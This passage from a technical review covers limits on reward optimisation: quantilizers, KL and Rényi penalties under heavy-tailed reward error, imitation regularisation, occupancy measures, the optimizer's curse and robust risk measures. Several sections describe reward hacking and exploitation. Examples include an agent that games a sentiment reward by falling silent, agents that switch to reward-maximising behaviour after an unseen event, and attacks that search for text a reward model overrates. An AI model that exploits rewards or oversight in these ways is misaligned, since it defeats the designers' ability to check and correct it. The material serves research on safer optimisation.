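Carey proves that if hidden rewards have an upper bound c, the quantilizer still has the best guarantee, with an expected hidden loss of at most (k + (1 − q)c)/q. If hidden rewards have no upper or lower bound, only exact imitation of the base policy has any guarantee. If hidden harm is bounded but hidden benefit is not, either imitation or full optimisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. Quantilizers are therefore suitable when the designers have already recorded the important benefits and worry mainly about side effects.

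Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations of three simulated tasks, each with a misleading reward. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the true goal was to move forward and stay upright. The quantilizers beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball game, and even there it did not strictly cover the networks, because they only approximated the demonstrators' behaviour.

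Repeated decisions also weaken the cap. If an agent makes five decisions and the cap allows a density ratio of 10 at each, a whole sequence can become 100,000 times as likely as under the trusted policy. A designer can avoid this by applying the cap to complete runs. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to agents that act over many steps in a world with finitely many states, treating the hidden cost as an unknown penalty in the reward. Its algorithm finds the best policy in polynomial time, so this is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning.

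### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

A developer who uses a KL limit usually hopes that the system will both improve on the base policy and avoid harm. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the system may do neither. They write the recorded reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. If X is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected U, an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy and almost no gain in V.

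The proof raises the probability that the error X exceeds a threshold t to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities of the outcomes above t. Because these outcomes average more than t, the expected error rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence from the trusted policy is about (c/t) ln(1/P[X > t]). If X has a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

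For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability x^(−3) for every x ≥ 1. Raising the chance of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds 15 to the expected reward and requires a divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of an error above 1,000,000 to 0.001% also adds 15, but requires a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The same problem makes entropic value at risk infinite for heavy-tailed losses.

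With a light tail, extreme errors are so rare that raising the expected error much requires a large KL divergence. If the error exceeds x with probability exp(−x), adding 10 to its expected value requires at least 7.6 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove in general that a KL limit bounds the expected value of any light-tailed quantity, and that the change in it vanishes as the limit goes to zero. This is why V barely moves in their result if V is light-tailed. The system has gained nothing, but it has not become much more harmful than the base policy either. If the true losses are heavy-tailed, the same proof shows that expected harm can also grow without limit with almost no KL divergence.

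Light tails alone do not ensure improvement. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the true value grow without limit when V has no upper bound and V and X are independent and light-tailed. Independence is a strong assumption, and they give a counterexample without it, in which V is normally distributed and the reward is noisy only when V is within one standard deviation of its mean. Selecting for ever higher rewards then favors large errors, which occur only in responses of ordinary quality, so the average V returns to its starting value.

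They find the same pattern in a system that accepts only responses with rewards above a threshold. If the reward's error is independent of the true value and has a much heavier tail, the average true value falls back to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q selects responses in much the same way. Its density-ratio cap still limits the harm, but making q smaller may eventually stop improving the results.

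Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B, have heavy-tailed rewards. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 7B. Most of the distributions looked approximately normal, although Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best one they found in 1% of its responses would gain only about 0.026 in reward while diverging from the trusted policy by 13.35 nats.

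This is evidence against the failure in those two models, but a search can cover only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Limiting the size of the reward would prevent the failure, but some true rewards are heavy-tailed. Capping a trading agent's reward, for example, would penalize all losses beyond the cap equally.

Later work has found cases where extreme rewards are easier to reach. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used TOMPA, which trains an attacking model to search for token sequences that a reward model overrates, and some of the resulting text is nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the reward from the attacked model kept rising, while the score from a separate reward model rose and then fell. The attack gave the reward model the response without the prompt, which made it an easier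 target than in ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence of order s > 1,

D_s(π ‖ π₀) = (1/(s − 1)) ln E_π₀[(π/π₀)^s],

which penalises large density ratios more strongly. It approaches KL as s goes to 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at s = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as s goes to infinity. The density-ratio, chi-squared and KL limits in the table above are therefore all Rényi limits of ln 10. Raising the order from 1 to 2 to infinity lowers the software agent's worst expected loss from about 317,900 to 30,099 to 1,001.

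They prove that a limit of any order above 1 gives a finite bound on the rise in expected reward if the chance of a reward above x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^b), up to scaling, for some positive b. This includes heavy tails with b below 1, but not power laws such as x^(−3). For a power law, the order needed depends on the exponent. By Hölder's inequality, a limit of order s gives a finite bound if the average of |X|^(s/(s − 1)) is finite, where X is the reward. Order 2 is enough for a tail of x^(−3), but a tail of x^(−1.5) requires an order above 3.

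In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with a small reward model and judged the results with a stronger reward model. They made the training reward heavy-tailed by raising its magnitude to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed during training. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off.

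The experiment supports the theory, but it does not isolate the effect of the divergence's order. The penalty weight was the same for every order, and a Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases, so the higher orders also penalised each policy at least as heavily. A KL penalty with a larger weight might have prevented some of the collapse. The heavy tails were also artificial, since common open reward models looked light-tailed when tested on ordinary prompts.

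### Imitations of a trusted policy

The guarantees so far concern closeness to the base policy the designer uses. For language models, this is usually a model trained to predict text written by people. The people may be trustworthy, but the model only approximates them, and Cohen and colleagues showed that a policy can be close to the model but very far from the people.

Suppose a careful engineer never takes the destructive action C, and a model trained on her work takes it once in 10,000 runs because the training data don't rule it out. The engineer's KL divergence from the model is only 0.0001 nats, so the model is an excellent imitation by the usual training measure. An agent that always takes C is within 10 nats of the model, but its divergence from the engineer is infinite. This is possible because KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, which would require two policies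 close to a third to be close to each other.

More training data may not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised imitator that considers every program that could explain the person's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues maximum reward. Data from before the event cannot distinguish the two, so if the extra instructions take 20 bits, the imitator must still give the longer program about a millionth of the original's weight.

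An agent trained for reward can exploit this weight by waiting for the new event and then switching to the reward-maximising behaviour. The switch adds at most about 0.69 nats of divergence per extra bit, or 14 nats for 20 bits, and continuing adds almost nothing. The theorem's bound depends on the description lengths of the reward, the event and a quantity related to the target score, but not on the amount of training data. More data leaves fewer simple events that have not yet happened, but the complexity of the simplest remaining one grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

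*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a measure of imitation error can fall in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Because the measure is an average, it can be small even when the imitator gives a forbidden action some probability.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their theory on Mixtral, an open language model, in a simulated conversation between a teacher and a student. The trained agent wrote the teacher's lines, and the original Mixtral wrote the student's and served as the base policy. The agent's reward was a sentiment score for each of the student's replies. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, with a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats. They ran four experiments at 10 nats and three at 20, and discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because the agent had learned too little.

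The agents learned to say nothing. Silence from the teacher tended to produce silence from the student, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. The agents used most of their KL budget on the first few replies, after which silence was the natural continuation and added very little divergence. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more empty replies and so earned more reward.

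GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and picked the better teacher. It picked the base model over the 10-nat agent in 84.7% of pairs and over the 20-nat agent in 88.7%. It picked the 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent in 82.3%. The tighter budget therefore reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent make any behaviour certain if the base policy shows it at least once in about 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers stay silent for a whole conversation even that often. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the base policy while being more than 10 nats from the people that policy imitates. The experiment shows how little divergence an agent needs to redirect an imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely choose. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not confirm the whole theory, because silence is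 simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator.

It also shows that KL per token is a misleading measure. Longer episodes with the same total KL budget had lower divergence per token, but empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter episodes when the budget was 10 nats, and more frequent when it was 20. The agent diverges once to change the course of the conversation and then benefits for longer.

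As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose regularising to a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible explanation of the person's behaviour assigns to it. Suppose two explanations of the engineer's behaviour remain plausible. One gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the other gives 0.5, 0.4999 and 0.0001. The pessimistic imitator gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0. These add up to 0.9, and the imitator asks for help the remaining 10% of the time.

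If the pessimistic imitator keeps the correct explanation, it never assigns an action a higher probability than the person does. A KL limit measured from the imitator is then at least as strict as the same limit measured from the person, and an agent with any finite budget can never take C. The same inequality makes a density-ratio cap equally safe. The designer can make the probability of losing the correct explanation as low as they want by sufficiently lowering the parameter that determines which explanations to keep.

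The need for help declines over time, since the sum of the cubes of the help probabilities is finite. But nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues had no practical approximation to test. They suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the set of explanations, but would not rely on such models where a catastrophe is possible, because the same explanation might be missing from all of them. An agent that must stay close to what people might do may miss solutions that no person would think of.

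### Actions and the states they lead to

A policy can choose nearly the same actions as the base policy and still end up in very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* gives an example from a simulator of diabetes treatment, where the recorded reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, and together these differences move the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

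Part of the problem is that the usual penalty on actions averages the KL divergence over steps. An average of 0.01 nats per step adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 steps. Limiting the total over a run also limits the divergence between the distributions of whole runs, and therefore of the states they reach. But for long runs, such a limit allows very little divergence per step.

*Correlated Proxies* instead compares occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps discounted. The paper assumes that the recorded and true rewards have a positive correlation r under the base policy's occupancy measure. Let ΔU be the rise in the average recorded reward over the base policy and ΔV the rise in the average true reward, each in units of its own standard deviation under the base policy. Then

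ΔV ≥ (1/r) (ΔU − √((1 − r²) χ²)),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. This is the mean-and-standard-deviation bound again, applied to the part of the recorded reward that does not correlate with the true reward. In the worst case, the new policy raises that part by its standard deviation times √χ².

With r = 0.8, a recorded gain of 1.5 standard deviations and a divergence of 4, the true reward rises by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the divergence is 9 instead, the lower bound is −0.375, so the true reward may have fallen. A designer who knows r can therefore check whether a trained policy is certain to improve on the trusted policy. The paper also proves that almost no limit on the divergence between action distributions can give such a guarantee in general.

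The table gives the median true reward, over five training runs, of policies trained in five environments with a flawed reward and various penalties. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands. The occupancy columns compare both states and actions.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | χ², actions | KL, occupancy | χ², occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
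| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up worse than the base policy. Penalties on actions prevented most of the damage but brought no real improvement in the pandemic and glucose tasks. Penalties on occupancy did better in all four environments where the two kinds of penalty differ. The choice between KL and chi-squared mattered less, except in the grid. For the language model, the gap between KL and chi-squared was 0.13, which is smaller than the spread between training runs with KL.

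These figures use the best weight for each type of penalty, and finding that weight requires the true reward, which a designer normally doesn't have. In the reported experiments, chi-squared and occupancy penalties also worked over a wider range of weights, which is more useful in practice. The results also depend on how the designer defines the occupancy measure. When only states were compared in the traffic task, the chi-squared penalty scored −2.18, barely better than the base policy.

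An occupancy measure is also hard to calculate. The researchers trained a second network to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and used its output to estimate the density ratio. That estimate is least reliable for situations the base policy almost never reaches, which often matter most for safety.

Even an exact occupancy measure gives little information about tail risk, because it pools all runs together. A delivery robot that spends 1% of every run blocking a fire exit can have the same occupancy measure as one that blocks it for all of one run in a hundred. The average harm per step is then the same, but the second robot's worst runs may be far more dangerous. A designer who wants to limit the total loss in a run has to compare distributions over whole runs.

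The distinction between actions and occupancy does not matter for a chatbot that gives a single reply, because the whole reply counts as one action and the chatbot does not influence which prompt it receives. When a language model holds a long conversation or uses tools, its earlier actions affect the situations it faces later, so the distinction applies again.

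## Optimising against an estimated model of the world

Designers usually estimate risk from a limited number of test runs or from a learned model of the world. Such an estimate can be right on average for any one policy and still be too low for the policy an optimiser picks, because the optimiser tends to pick policies whose risk is underestimated.

### Selection bias

Suppose a software agent can choose among 100 scripts, each of which fails in 5% of runs and loses 100 when it fails. The designer tests every script 50 times and averages the losses. For a script chosen before the tests, this average is an unbiased estimate of the true expected loss, which is 5. But each script has a 7.7% chance of not failing in any of its 50 runs, so about eight of the 100 will have an estimated loss of zero. An agent that minimises the estimated loss will pick one of these eight, although its true expected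 loss is still 5.

The choice does no harm here because all the scripts are equally bad. But if we add a script that never fails and earns less than the others, an agent that maximises reward under a cap on estimated risk will prefer one of the eight lucky scripts to the safe one. Adding more bad scripts gives the agent more lucky ones to choose from. Longer tests help. With 200 runs per script, the chance that any of the 100 bad scripts looks perfect falls to about 0.35%.

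Statisticians call this bias the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a minimum is at most the minimum of the averages. More data shrinks the gap between estimated and true risk, but *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) notes that the probability that the true cost exceeds the predicted cost does not vanish as the sample grows. *A Pareto Dominance Principle for Data-Driven Optimization* (2020) calls this probability the out-of-sample disappointment and proposes minimising the estimated risk while keeping it small.

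Estimates of entropic risk are also biased downwards, even for a fixed policy, because the logarithm of a sample average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true average. An agent that loses 10 with probability 0.01 has an entropic risk of 5.40 at θ = 1, but estimates from 50 runs average only about 2.5. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) finds that a standard correction for the optimizer's curse still underestimates the entropic risk because it does not remove this bias.

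Testing the chosen script on 50 new runs gives an unbiased estimate of its expected loss, provided the designer does not keep switching scripts until one passes. New runs do not help if the simulator that produces them is wrong. Reinforcement learning researchers call it model exploitation when a policy trained in such a simulator does well there but badly in reality.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines two models of the world as exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper proves that when the agent can choose any policy, including those that change over time, two models are exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them rates all policies equal. Restricting the agent to a finite list of policies does not always prevent this. Because the definition counts even tiny reversals, the theorem does not show that the harm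 is large. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which a weaker guarantee against exploitability holds.

Measurements of the effect are harder to interpret. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the return several planners predicted in a learned model with the return they then received. The predictions were too high by 2.05 to 2.19 for 10-step plans and by 2.41 to 2.56 for 30-step plans. But the planners used a value estimate that was optimistic by design, and the paper found no evidence that its gradient-based planner exploited the model more than random sampling did.

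### An option that wins in every observation

Estimated risk can even fall without limit. Suppose investment A gained 2 in one month and 1 in the next, while investment B gained 1 and then 0. An investor with one unit of money puts w units in A and 1 − w in B, where a negative amount means selling borrowed units of B. The total gain is 1 + w in the first month and w in the second. The worst observed loss is −w, and the investor can make it as low as she likes by selling more borrowed units of B to buy A.

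*Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures* (Kondor and Varga-Haszonits, 2008) proved that, under every coherent risk measure, if one portfolio beats another throughout the sample, the estimated risk has no minimum and goes to minus infinity. The proof uses all four axioms of coherence, and the paper left open whether other measures have the same problem. Monotonicity and translation invariance are enough to cause it. Let A beat B by at least m > 0 in every observation, and let Y be the loss of any portfolio. Adding λ units of A and selling λ units of B brings the loss to Y − λm or lower in every observation, so the estimated risk is at most ρ(Y) − λm. The entropic measure and VaR satisfy both axioms, so they fail in the same way.

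A ρ-arbitrage can exist even when the probability model is correct, but one found in an estimated model may be due to chance in the sample. If no investment is truly better than another and returns are normally distributed, the chance that one of two investments beats the other every time is 1/2 after two observations and 1/512 after ten. With more investments, the investor can also combine them into portfolios that win every time. With ten investments, the formula that Kondor and Varga-Haszonits use gives a 32% chance of such a portfolio after 20 observations and a 0.015% chance after 40. These figures are exact for the worst-case measure and lower bounds for other coherent measures. Minimising estimated CVaR can lead to unlimited positions even when no portfolio wins every time, and preventing this takes more data as α grows.

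Limits on position size keep the estimated risk finite, but Kondor and Varga-Haszonits argue that they only hide the problem. The optimiser takes the largest position allowed in whichever investment happened to come out best in the sample, and the next sample may lead it to a different limit. They consider this worse than an infinite solution in one respect, because a solution at a limit is much easier to overlook.

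AI agents can run into the same problem when they test a gamble and then enlarge it. At size λ, the untested script from the discussion of tail sensitivity gains 2.5λ with probability 0.99 and loses 10λ otherwise. With the correct probabilities, the entropic measure at θ = 1 allows λ up to about 0.42. But the script has a 60.5% chance of succeeding in all 50 test runs. If it does, the risk estimated from those runs is −2.5λ under every measure that is monotone and translation invariant, and the gamble looks acceptable at any size.

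Fitting a smooth distribution to the data reduces the problem but does not remove it. *The instability of downside risk measures* (Varga-Haszonits and Kondor, 2008) studies investors who correctly assume normal returns but have to estimate the means and covariances. VaR and CVaR then both equal φ times the standard deviation, minus the mean gain, where φ depends on the measure and its level. With many investments, an optimum exists only if the number of investments divided by the number of observations is below φ²/(1 + φ²). At the 1% level, this limit is 0.844 for VaR and 0.877 for CVaR, so 100 investments require about 119 observations for VaR and 115 for CVaR. CVaR calculated directly from past losses requires about 200.

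Even when an optimum exists, it can be a poor choice. With 100 investments and 200 observations, their formula implies that the portfolio with the lowest fitted CVaR at 1% has about 1.5 times the true risk of the best portfolio.

In *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall*, Kondor (2014) blames the problem on downside risk measures in general, not on coherence. He still considers CVaR a sensible choice for regulators, but wants banks to add regularisation, such as a penalty on large positions. If each extra unit of a position lowers the estimated risk by m and the penalty is c times the square of the position, the optimiser stops at m/(2c), which is finite but depends as much on the designer's choice of c as on the data. Minimising variance instead gives finite positions if there are more observations than investments, because variance penalises gains as well as losses. This is also why variance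 violates monotonicity.

### Small errors in the model

Embrechts, Schied and Wang (2019), in *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures*, study optimisation under a model that is almost right. An investor picks the position with the lowest risk under her best model. They call the position's risk under that model the perceived risk, and its risk under the true model the actual risk. An optimisation is robust in their sense if the actual risk approaches the perceived risk as the model approaches the truth.

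In their examples, the investor has to raise a fixed sum by agreeing to bear losses in some states of the world. Suppose she can bear a loss of up to 100 in each state and minimises VaR at 5%. She typically takes the full loss of 100 in states to which she assigns a total probability of exactly 5%, and a smaller loss, say 10, in all the others. The perceived VaR is 10. If the states with the full loss really have a total probability of 5.1%, the actual VaR is 100.

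An investor who minimises CVaR might instead take the loss of 100 in states with a total probability of 4% and lose nothing in the others, which gives a CVaR of 80. If the true probability is 4.1%, the CVaR is 82. Embrechts and colleagues prove that minimising VaR is not robust in any of the three problems they study, while minimising CVaR generally is. Earlier work found VaR more robust, but it applied both measures to the same fixed position, whereas in practice the choice of measure also determines which positions people take.

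The result for CVaR has conditions. If the investor's losses have no upper or lower limit, a solution exists only if no state's price exceeds 1/α times its probability, which is also the condition for a complete market to have essentially no ρ-arbitrage. CVaR, too, can jump when a model error that is small by some measures of distance conceals a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

These conditions explain why the result does not conflict with that of Kondor and Varga-Haszonits. A short sample in which one investment always outperforms the others violates the condition on prices, so CVaR has no minimum. If positions have limits, a minimum exists, but robustness guarantees only that the gap between perceived and actual risk shrinks to zero as the model error does. It does not determine how large the gap is for a model fitted to 20 observations.

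Embrechts and colleagues also tested whether minimising the worst VaR over a range of nearby models would help. In the one case they could solve, the optimisation became robust, but the investor still concentrated a large loss in a small set of states. An agent that maximises reward under a VaR cap has the same incentive to concentrate large losses in the 5% of outcomes that the cap ignores.

### The effect of a wrong tail probability

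CVaR changes continuously with the model, but it can change fast. For the untested script, CVaR at 5% is zero if the probability of failure is 1%. If the true probability is 2%, CVaR is (0.02 × 10λ − 0.03 × 2.5λ)/0.05 = 2.5λ. A cap of 1 then limits λ to 0.4, whereas any λ meets the cap under the mistaken estimate of 1%.

This error is easy to make because CVaR divides tail probabilities by α, so an error of one percentage point counts as 20 points at the 5% level and as 100 at the 1% level. For example, a script that fails 2% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at most once in 100 test runs, which gives an estimated CVaR of zero or less. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) finds the same factor of 1/α in the difficulty of learning how the world responds to an agent's actions.

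The entropic measure is less sensitive to this particular error. Doubling the probability of failure from 1% to 2% lowers the largest acceptable λ only from about 0.42 to 0.34, because each extra unit of λ multiplies the weight of a failure in the calculation by exp(10). But the measure still can't account for a failure whose estimated probability is zero.

### Events missing from the data

In the motorway experiment, an accident with a probability of 0.001 has an 88% chance of appearing in none of the gatekeepers' 128 simulated futures. If it doesn't appear and nothing else causes a loss, every risk measure calculated from the sample is zero, including the worst case. A 95% chance of seeing the accident at least once requires about 3,000 futures.

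A designer can allow for this by working out which accident probabilities are implausible given the sample. After 128 futures without an accident, probabilities above 2.3% are implausible at the 95% confidence level. If an accident would cost 100, a cautious designer could therefore use a CVaR at 5% of 46 instead of zero. This applies only if the designer chose the policy before drawing the sample, since using the sample to choose it favours scripts that avoided accidents there by luck.

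More samples do not help if the simulator cannot produce the accident. A driving simulator without pedestrians will never show a collision with one. The designer needs a way to consider models other than the nominal one to account for such events.

### Four ways to allow for other models

| Approach | Can include events the nominal model rules out | Law-invariant under the nominal model | Typical source of excessive caution |
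|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over a list of models | If a listed model includes them | Not in general | One extreme model decides the result |
| KL ball | No | Yes | Rare losses that the model does include |
| Wasserstein ball | Yes | Not in general | Disasters that the action could not cause |
| Bayesian average | If a model with positive weight includes them | Not in general | A prior that is too pessimistic |

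The designer calculates the risk under each model in a list and takes the highest. If the script's probability of failure is 1%, 2% or 3% in three models, its CVaR at 5% is 0, 2.5λ or 5λ, so the designer uses 5λ. An optimiser can then exploit only errors that all the models share, but models trained on the same data may share many.

This approach gives up law invariance with good reason, because it can then treat the delivery robot's measured 1% chance of a collision differently from the guessed 1% chance of a frozen sensor. Suppose each event would cause a loss of 100, and a second model raises the sensor's probability to 4% but leaves the collision's at 1%. The worst-case CVaR at 5% then rises from 20 to 80 for the sensor and stays at 20 for the collision. *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* (2024) points out that a law-invariant measure may have a very different value under the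 assumed model than under the true one.

The worst-case CVaR still satisfies a weaker form of law invariance: two losses get the same risk if they have the same distribution under every model on the list. This holds because two losses with the same distribution under a given model have the same CVaR under that model, a property that *A Framework for Measures of Risk under Uncertainty* (2021) considers always desirable.

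### KL balls and Wasserstein balls

A designer who doesn't want to list alternative models can use all models within some distance of the nominal one. Measuring that distance by KL divergence gives EVaR, which keeps law invariance, but every model in the set then assigns zero probability to any event that has zero probability under the nominal model. EVaR can therefore give a lot of weight to a rare event that appeared once in the data and none to one that never appeared.

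The exclusion is even more severe for continuous outcomes. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes that a KL ball centred on a finite sample never contains the true distribution if that distribution has a density. Smoothing the sample first avoids this, but the smoothing then determines which unseen events have positive probability.

The Wasserstein distance instead measures the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another, where movement is the probability moved times the distance it travels between states. It stays finite even when probability moves to a state that has zero probability under the nominal model. For this reason, *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) recommends Wasserstein balls for problems with rare, discrete events.

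With one safe state and one disaster at distance D from it, a Wasserstein ball of radius ε raises the probability of the disaster from q to q + ε/D. If ε/D is 4%, nominal probabilities of 0, 1% and 10% become 4%, 5% and 14%. CVaR at 5% would multiply the nominal probabilities by 20, capped at 100%, which gives 0, 20% and 100%. A Wasserstein ball therefore suits a designer who worries more about disasters the model omits than about disasters whose probability it understates.

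Ganguly and Křetínský (2026), in *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, compared the distances on a small example with a cliff. Under the nominal model, the agent never falls and has an expected gain of 57.5. With a radius of 0.25, the worst expected loss is 3.4 for a KL ball and 345 for a Wasserstein ball. They write that only the Wasserstein ball includes models in which the agent falls, but in their results a total variation ball also includes one, where the agent falls with probability 25% and the expected loss is 217.5. The radii are also not comparable, because a Wasserstein radius depends on the unit of distance.

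In a companion paper, *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026), they prove that the Wasserstein measure is coherent. For a small radius it often equals

E_P[L] + ε · Lip(L),

where Lip(L) is the steepest rise in loss per unit of distance between two states. They also raised the loss of a disaster with a nominal probability of zero from 50 to 1,000. EVaR did not change, while the Wasserstein measure rose by 807.5. That is 85% of the increase in the loss, so the worst-case model must have made the disaster very likely.

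The formula shows why the measure is not law-invariant. Suppose a robot can drive on flat ground or along a cliff, and the nominal model gives it no chance of falling on either route. Both routes then have the same loss distribution, but the robot is closer to falling on the cliff. If a fall is a loss of 100 and lies at distance 1 from the cliff path and 10 from the flat one, a radius of 0.05 gives risks of 5 and 0.5. This difference seems right, but it depends entirely on the distances, which the designer has to choose. Measuring distance between losses instead would restore law invariance, but if losses have no upper bound, every policy's risk would rise by exactly ε and the ranking of policies would not change.

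Wasserstein balls can also penalise an action for a disaster it cannot cause. In another example from Ganguly and Křetínský, an agent crosses a bridge that may be benign or hostile. Crawling succeeds on both types of bridge, for a net gain of 80, but sprinting succeeds only on the benign one. The ball's radius equals the entropy of the agent's belief about the bridge, so the agent becomes less cautious as it learns. When the agent thinks both types are equally likely, the worst-case loss from crawling is 682, because the ball includes models in which crawling ends in a fall, even though this cannot happen on either type of bridge. An agent whose worst-case loss is capped at 100 would refuse to cross at all.

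Without a cap, this caution doesn't change the agent's choice in the example. The agent crawls until it is 98.3% sure that the bridge is benign and then sprints, but an agent that only maximises expected reward would switch at the same point. Tying the radius to the agent's own uncertainty also gives almost no protection to an agent that is confident and wrong. A designer can set a minimum radius to prevent this.

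### Robust and Bayesian reinforcement learning

In Wasserstein-robust reinforcement learning, an imagined adversary replaces the model's prediction for each state and action with the most damaging one within a given Wasserstein distance of it. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as training against every model reachable with a bounded amount of transport. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) develops a gradient method for this training and describes an algorithm by Coache and Jaimungal that also replaces expected loss with distortion risk measures.

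Using a separate ball for each step can make a policy very cautious over a long run. If the adversary can add 0.1% to the chance of a collision at each of 100 steps, a safe run ends up with a 9.5% chance of a collision. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead optimises the CVaR of the whole run. The adversary then has a single budget for all the steps, but it cannot add runs that the model rules out.

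*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) accepts that worst-case training curbs model exploitation, but criticises it as too pessimistic. The Bayesian alternative averages over the models, weighting each by its credibility. If models with failure probabilities of 1% and 3% are equally credible, the average is 2% and the script's CVaR is 2.5λ, compared with 5λ in the worst case. The result is law-invariant under the averaged model, but not under either original model.

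*Risk measures under model uncertainty* (Cuchiero, Gazzani and Klein, 2022) gives conditions under which the worst-case risk over models equals the risk under such an average. They require the risk measure to give the same risk under any two models that agree on which events are possible. Ordinary CVaR does not do this, so a regulator who uses it has to choose between the two approaches.

Averaging also protects against missing events and selection bias, but only if the prior weights are sound. If every accident probability from 0 to 1 is equally credible at first, 128 futures without an accident leave an average probability of 1/130. For a loss of 100, CVaR at 5% is then 15.4. The sample alone gives zero, and the true value would be 2 if the accident probability were 0.001. Selecting a policy does not bias the averaged estimate, because it already takes into account all the data the optimiser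 used.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) compares penalising uncertainty with a Bayesian approach on a choice between two slot machines over 100 rounds. The training data covered only one machine, which paid out half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always played that machine. The Bayesian agent tried the other one briefly and then kept to whichever was better. It earned slightly less than the penalised agent when the new machine was worse, and much more when the new machine was better.

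They then tested a Bayesian method on 33 datasets from standard benchmarks. It roughly matched the leading conservative methods overall and set new records on seven. Without the penalties, overestimated values became a central problem. Simulating hundreds of steps ahead reduced the overestimation because the agent relied less on its own value estimates. The method stopped each simulation when the models' predictions differed too much.

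These tests measured average return, and trying an unfamiliar option used up at most a few rounds. If one trial could destroy a customer database, a Bayesian agent that maximises expected reward might still run it if the average gain were high enough. Applying CVaR or the entropic measure to the averaged model would make the agent more cautious about the trial, but only if at least one model with positive weight includes that outcome.

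## Time consistency: limits on agents that plan and replan

The other axioms apply to a policy that a designer scores once, before it runs. An agent that replans scores its remaining options again at every step, with more information each time. If the later scores rank the options differently from the first ones, the agent may drop the plan that the designer approved, even though the plan allowed for everything that has happened so far. The time consistency axiom rules this out.

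A static risk measure evaluates the total loss L of a run once, at the start. A dynamic risk measure is a sequence of conditional risk measures ρ_t, each of which gives the risk based on what the agent knows at time t. The value of ρ_t is therefore uncertain at the start. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) shows that time consistency is equivalent to the recursion ρ_t(L) = ρ_t(ρ_{t+1}(L)), so today's risk equals the risk of tomorrow's risk value. A designer can use this recursion to build a nested measure by choosing a risk measure for each step and applying them backwards from the end of the run.

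### A plan that the agent abandons

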